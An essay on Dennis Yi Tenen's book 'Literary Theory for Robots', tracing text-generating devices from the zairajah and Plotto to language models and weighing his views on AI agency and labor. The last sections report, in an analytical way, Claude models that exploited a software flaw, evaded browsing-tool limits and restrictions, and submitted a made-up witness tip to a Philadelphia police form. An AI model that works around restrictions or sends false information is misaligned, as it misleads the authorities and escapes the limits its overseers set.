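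### From stories to their makers

Tenen's current research applies a similar idea to the people who write fiction. *Fast Fiction Papers*, from Columbia University's Narrative Intelligence Lab, is a series of studies on how industrial writing techniques, ready-made forms and shared authorship left traces in popular prose. The first is "The Standardization of Fast Fiction".

Tenen's planned third book, *Author Function: A Literary History of Artificial Intelligence*, is also about authorship. "Author function" is Michel Foucault's term for the role an author's name plays in a culture, such as grouping texts together and making someone answerable for them. A function is also a basic unit of a computer program, and Tenen probably intends both meanings. *Publications and Works in Progress* forecast the book for 2024, but Columbia University still described it as under contract in 2026, and it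 does not appear to have come out by December of that year.

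## Literary Theory for Robots and his view of artificial intelligence

Tenen got the idea for *Literary Theory for Robots* when Gmail began to finish his sentences. He told Harvard Gazette that this was plainly changing what literacy meant, and that the search for its origins led him to medieval Arabic philosophy, which he tried to read with Google Translate. Norton published the book in February 2024, a little over a year after ChatGPT appeared, in a series of short books called Norton Shorts. The argument runs roughly as follows:

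1. Writers have always relied on tools. A dictionary, a letter template or a plot formula stores other people's work in a form that the next writer can reuse.
2. Computers now run these "paper machines" automatically, which makes them faster but "does not bring them to life", in the words of W. W. Norton's *Literary Theory for Robots*.
3. What people call artificial intelligence is therefore the labor of a great many people, which reaches the user through a machine.

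The first step is hard to dispute, but the other two depend on how closely a language model resembles the older tools. Tenen's evidence for the resemblance is a history of devices that produced text.

### A chart, a box and a book of plots

One of the oldest is the zairajah, a divination chart that the historian Ibn Khaldun described in the fourteenth century. It had concentric circles on one side and a grid of several thousand cells on the other, some with letters or numbers in them. The user wrote down a question, split it into letters and noted which sign of the zodiac was rising. The user then calculated from these which letters to take from the chart, and the letters formed a rhymed answer when read in order. Ibn Khaldun admired the technique but didn't believe that it could reveal the future. He thought it could only produce words that suited the wording of the question.

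In the seventeenth century, the German polymath Athanasius Kircher built his Mathematical Organ, a box of wooden slats. According to Publishers Weekly's review of *Literary Theory for Robots*, it could "compose music, write poetry" and do advanced math if the user arranged the slats properly. For music, Kircher used a method he had published in 1650. He wrote short phrases in advance and sorted them by the number of syllables they could carry, so a user only had to pick one for each line of a hymn and copy it out. The poet Quirinus Kuhlmann objected that people who used the box would parrot information without gaining real knowledge, much as teachers now complain about chatbots.

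Commercial fiction had its own versions. William Wallace Cook's manual *Plotto* (1928) offers 15 kinds of protagonist, 62 kinds of action and 15 kinds of ending, which combine into 13,950 basic plots. Each action leads to numbered scenes of conflict, and each scene lists others that could come before or after it. Erle Stanley Gardner, who wrote the Perry Mason novels, spun cardboard wheels to choose his complications. In *Writing Was Always Magical*, a June 2025 interview with Gurung in Public Seminar, Tenen cited Perry Mason as an example of novels written "through algorithms".

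A person had put in every piece that could come out of any of these devices. Kircher composed the phrases and Cook wrote the conflicts, so their users were literally using someone else's work.

Tenen goes further, telling Gurung that "there is a lineage" from the divination practices of Buddhism, Islam and Kabbalah to pulp fiction and Broadway, and that early computer researchers began by putting the paper machines into code. Parts of this are well supported. Leibniz read Kircher, for instance, and some story-writing programs of the 1960s and 1970s worked like plot manuals. But a resemblance between a medieval chart and a cardboard wheel doesn't show that Gardner's generation learned from the chart. Modern language models also owe much more to a different tradition that began with counting.

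### Markov's letters

In 1913 the Russian mathematician Andrei Markov published a study of the first 20,000 letters of Pushkin's verse novel *Eugene Onegin*, not counting the two Russian letters that have no sound of their own. He wanted to disprove a rival's claim that the laws of probability fail when each event depends on the one before, and had no interest in generating text.

Markov found 8,638 vowels and 11,362 consonants. If each letter were independent of the last, about 3,700 vowels would follow another vowel. He counted only 1,104. His totals give these chances for the next letter:

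| Previous letter | Next is a vowel | Next is a consonant |
|---|---|---|
| Vowel | 12.8% | 87.2% |
| Consonant | 66.3% | 33.7% |

Someone who knows only the totals should always guess "consonant", and will be right 57 percent of the time. Seeing the previous letter and guessing the opposite type raises that to 75 percent. Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, used the same idea in 1948 to produce English text. He picked a letter, opened a book at random, read until he found that letter, wrote down the one after it, and repeated this with the new letter.

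A language model also predicts what comes next, but it uses billions of adjustable numbers instead of a table. A table wouldn't work because, with a vocabulary of 50,000 word pieces, covering every possible run of ten would take about 10^47 rows, and almost none of those runs have ever appeared in any text. Training changes the model's numbers little by little until similar passages lead to similar predictions. The model can take thousands of words into account at once. Companies then train it further by rewarding it for giving answers people prefer and for completing tasks.

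This weakens Tenen's second step. Cook could explain why any scene was in *Plotto*, but nobody wrote the rules inside a language model, and engineers can only partly read them. The labor behind the text is still human, as Tenen says, but no one chose the output, or even its pieces, the way Kircher chose his phrases.

### Understanding, labor and blame

When the Harvard Gazette asked about words like "learns" and "understands", Tenen used weather forecasting as an example. His answer to whether a forecasting model understands weather was "I guess, kind of, maybe, metaphorically," and he gave a similar answer for models that write: "In some ways perhaps, but mostly no." He added that understanding is by definition a human concept. If so, no test could show that a machine understands, and his answer reveals little about what a machine can do, such as how well it forecasts storms.

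He is less careful in a passage from the book quoted in Shepherd Express' article *Literary Theory for Robots*, where he says that people "certainly do not produce language in our minds by statistical probabilities". Psychologists have known for decades that people read predictable words faster than surprising ones, so the brain does some predicting. Whether people also speak that way is an open question, so "certainly" is too strong.

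His argument about labor is more original. It's easier to say that a phone completes a message than to credit the engineering team and the dozen research papers behind its software, but Tenen thinks this shorthand hides both work and responsibility. The filter that keeps horrible content off Facebook gets the credit for work done by people who had to look at such content all day to train it. If a self-driving car kills someone, the fault may lie with the driver, the engineers, the company or even the road, and saying "the car did it" ends the inquiry before anyone has worked out who or what was to blame. He had already studied this problem in novels, under the name of distributed agency.

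Tenen also hopes that this view will make people feel they have a say. "You have a voice," he told Harvard Gazette, because generative AI learned from everyone's writing. He calls the result "a gigantic cooperative effort", but many of the people involved never agreed to cooperate. In 2025 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by writers whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries, including Library Genesis, which Tenen's Piracy Lab had studied a decade earlier. "Collective labor" accurately describes where the text came from, but it leaves open who should be paid.

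Tenen is optimistic about jobs. He told Publishers Weekly in 2023 that he didn't see chatbots as a threat to professional writers, since people have always written with the help of technology. In the 2025 interview he predicted that writing will become more like directing a film, with an author who coordinates tools and passes a text through one filter after another. He compared writers to photographers, who he said "do very well today" despite phone cameras. Some do, but the Chicago Sun-Times dismissed its entire photography staff in 2013 and asked reporters to take pictures with their phones.

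Tenen concedes that work loses its economic value once a machine can do it. Two centuries ago, he points out, a person could earn a living in a small town just by reading aloud. Mass literacy ended that trade and left everyone better off, and he expects human talent to stay above the average that AI sets. That may be true of talent in general but not help a particular copywriter. He also doubts that audiences will lose interest in human authors, because "literature is a human game" and few people would watch robots play football.

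### How worried is he?

Tenen told the Harvard Gazette that technology "will neither save us nor destroy us" and that learning its history makes people less anxious. He told Gurung that AI is the result of a long history of human labor "rather than an existential threat". He was more guarded in his Columbia News interview with Glasberg (2024), despite its reassuring headline, *Don’t Worry, AI Isn’t Taking Over the World*. He changed the question to whether he worries about technology taking over the world, and replied, "Not really and all the time." He explained that humans have lived with technology for millennia, but that it "constantly poses challenges to our well-being".

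Finding a fact once took a trip to a distant archive, then a walk to the bookshelf, then a few seconds with a search engine. He also told Glasberg that he expects the distance to keep shrinking until information systems are part of the human body, "a neuron's pulse away from the word".

Tenen is calm about AI because people also feared earlier writing tools, and those fears faded. This history is a reasonable guide to how people will feel about AI in thirty years, but it is less useful for judging what AI can do, because none of the earlier tools could act without a person operating it.

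### What reviewers made of the book

In her New York Times review of February 7, 2024, Jennifer Szalai called the book "surprising, funny and resolutely unintimidating" and praised Tenen for presenting complex ideas "at human scale". Both quotations come from an excerpt that W. W. Norton uses to sell the book, so they are naturally among her most favorable comments. Publishers Weekly found the book "thought-provoking".

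A reviewer for the Milwaukee newspaper Shepherd Express called the book "often-brilliant" but "a bit glib" about work. Tenen writes that today's scribes and scholars can move on to more creative tasks, but the reviewer asks who will pay them a living wage. This is the best short objection to Tenen's optimism, and the comparison with photographers doesn't answer it.

Steve Donoghue hated the book. In Open Letters Review's *Literary Theory for Robots by Dennis Yi Tenen*, he objects to its first sentence, "Computers love to read", because computers neither love nor read. Much of the review is abuse, but this point is fair. Tenen wants people to stop crediting machines with human powers, yet he opens his book by doing so, and he used the line again in an essay for TIME that month. He was surely joking, and he told the Harvard Gazette that he chose a light tone to carry dense material, but the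 joke still works against his argument. Donoghue is also right to dispute Tenen's claim that nobody would need calculators if everyone were a mathematical genius, since people mostly use them to save time on ordinary sums.

The style divided other readers as well. Barker, in *Literary Theory for Robots*, a review on his own website, called the book "wildly unfocused" and said he had bought it expecting something concise. The book goes from Ibn Khaldun to chatbots in well under 200 pages, so it has to move fast. Whether that feels lively or scattered probably depends on how much of the history the reader already knows.

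### The false tip in Philadelphia

Glasberg writes that, in Tenen's view, nobody should mistake machine intelligence for a magical genie "capable of self-directed thought or action". The phrase is hers, but it matches what Tenen told Gurung a year later, when he called templates "inert" and said he was frustrated with "people assigning AI agency". In early 2024 most people knew AI as a chat window where they typed questions. By 2026 companies were using models as agents, which open web pages, fill in forms and run programs without anyone approving each step.

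Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use*, published on October 9, 2026, describes four kinds of unwanted behavior by Claude models. The models exploited a basic software flaw to run commands on a server, submitted a sensitive form on a real website, got around a restriction to reach data that required a token or a fee, and used link-shortening services to evade the limits of their own browsing tool. Some of the sites belonged to American government agencies. Anthropic judged the real-world impact to be minimal.

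In the best-known case, Anthropic told Claude Haiku 4.5 to make up example tasks on randomly chosen web pages and carry them out. On July 18, one of those pages was a Philadelphia police site about unsolved murders, and the model filled in the tip form as if it were a witness. It wrote, "I recall seeing someone matching the description," and placed the sighting near the street named on the page, according to ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026). The tip went to spam and never reached a detective. Anthropic's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying things and submitting anything destructive, but did not prohibit submitting forms.

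The model, not an employee, chose the task, the form and the false lead it sent to the police. The claim that AI lacks self-directed action is therefore now wrong if "self-directed" means selecting one's own steps. The claim holds up better if the phrase means having one's own aims, because the model had been assigned to invent tasks and the false lead was a bad way of doing so. When Anthropic reviewed more serious incidents in September, in which Claude models had taken harmful actions against real systems, it found no evidence of goals beyond the assigned task.

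Most of the behavior in the October report fits less easily into a history of paper machines than the tip does. Anthropic calls it "persistence", meaning that when Claude can't complete a task as given, it "works around a restriction instead of stopping" (quoted in Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, 2026). Kircher's box could not do this, so if the slats had no phrase of the right length, the user had to think of something else.

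### Who answers for it

Tenen's view does much better on responsibility. Both news headlines name the company but present the AI model as the one who acted, which is the habit he complains about. The police were more precise, saying that technology companies must keep their systems from submitting false information to law enforcement and that Anthropic must strengthen its safeguards. Saying "the AI did it" would hide the decisions people at Anthropic made. They sent a model to live websites, wrote rules with a gap in them and let it submit forms unchecked. The company discovered the tip on September 28, 72 days after the model sent it, and told the police nine days later. ABC News reports that the police called the delay "unacceptable".

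"Anthropic did it" is also incomplete, because engineers who want to prevent a repeat have to study what the model tends to do. Fortune reports that the company is changing its training for that reason. It is natural to describe such a tendency in a sentence with Claude as the subject, and doing so doesn't have to excuse anyone.

The idea of collective labor also leaves unclear who is to blame for what an AI system does. The people who answer for a system should be those who could have changed what it did or stopped it, and they are far fewer than those whose words went into it. If all the millions of people who contributed to Claude shared the blame, so would someone whose old forum post ended up in the training data, which would be absurd. Tenen's example of the car suggests that control matters, since he lists people and institutions with some control over the accident, but he gives no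 rule for dividing the fault among them.

He doesn't seem to have commented publicly on the 2026 incidents. His last dated lecture on AI, listed in Ohio State's *Manufacturing Intelligence* (2025), was in December 2025, before they happened. His best reply therefore has to be reconstructed, mostly from the book. In a passage that even Open Letters Review found thought-provoking, Tenen writes that if AI is intelligent, "it is intelligent in the way of a collective". He adds that it thinks like a state and understands like a corporation. States and corporations regularly do things that none of their members chose. A benefits office can cut off a family by mistake even when every clerk has followed the rules, and nobody concludes that the office has a mind. On this reading, we should expect unintended actions from collective labor, so the false tip supports his view.

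It's a good reply, but it would require Tenen to give up the claim that models are as inert as templates. People do say that corporations act, and courts hold them liable for it, so an AI that resembles a corporation has agency of at least that kind. Tenen would have to say instead that models borrow their agency from people, who remain responsible for it. The comparison is also weakest in the riskiest cases. A clerk in a benefits office may notice the mistake and refuse to sign the letter, but in July no human being stood between the model and the police form.
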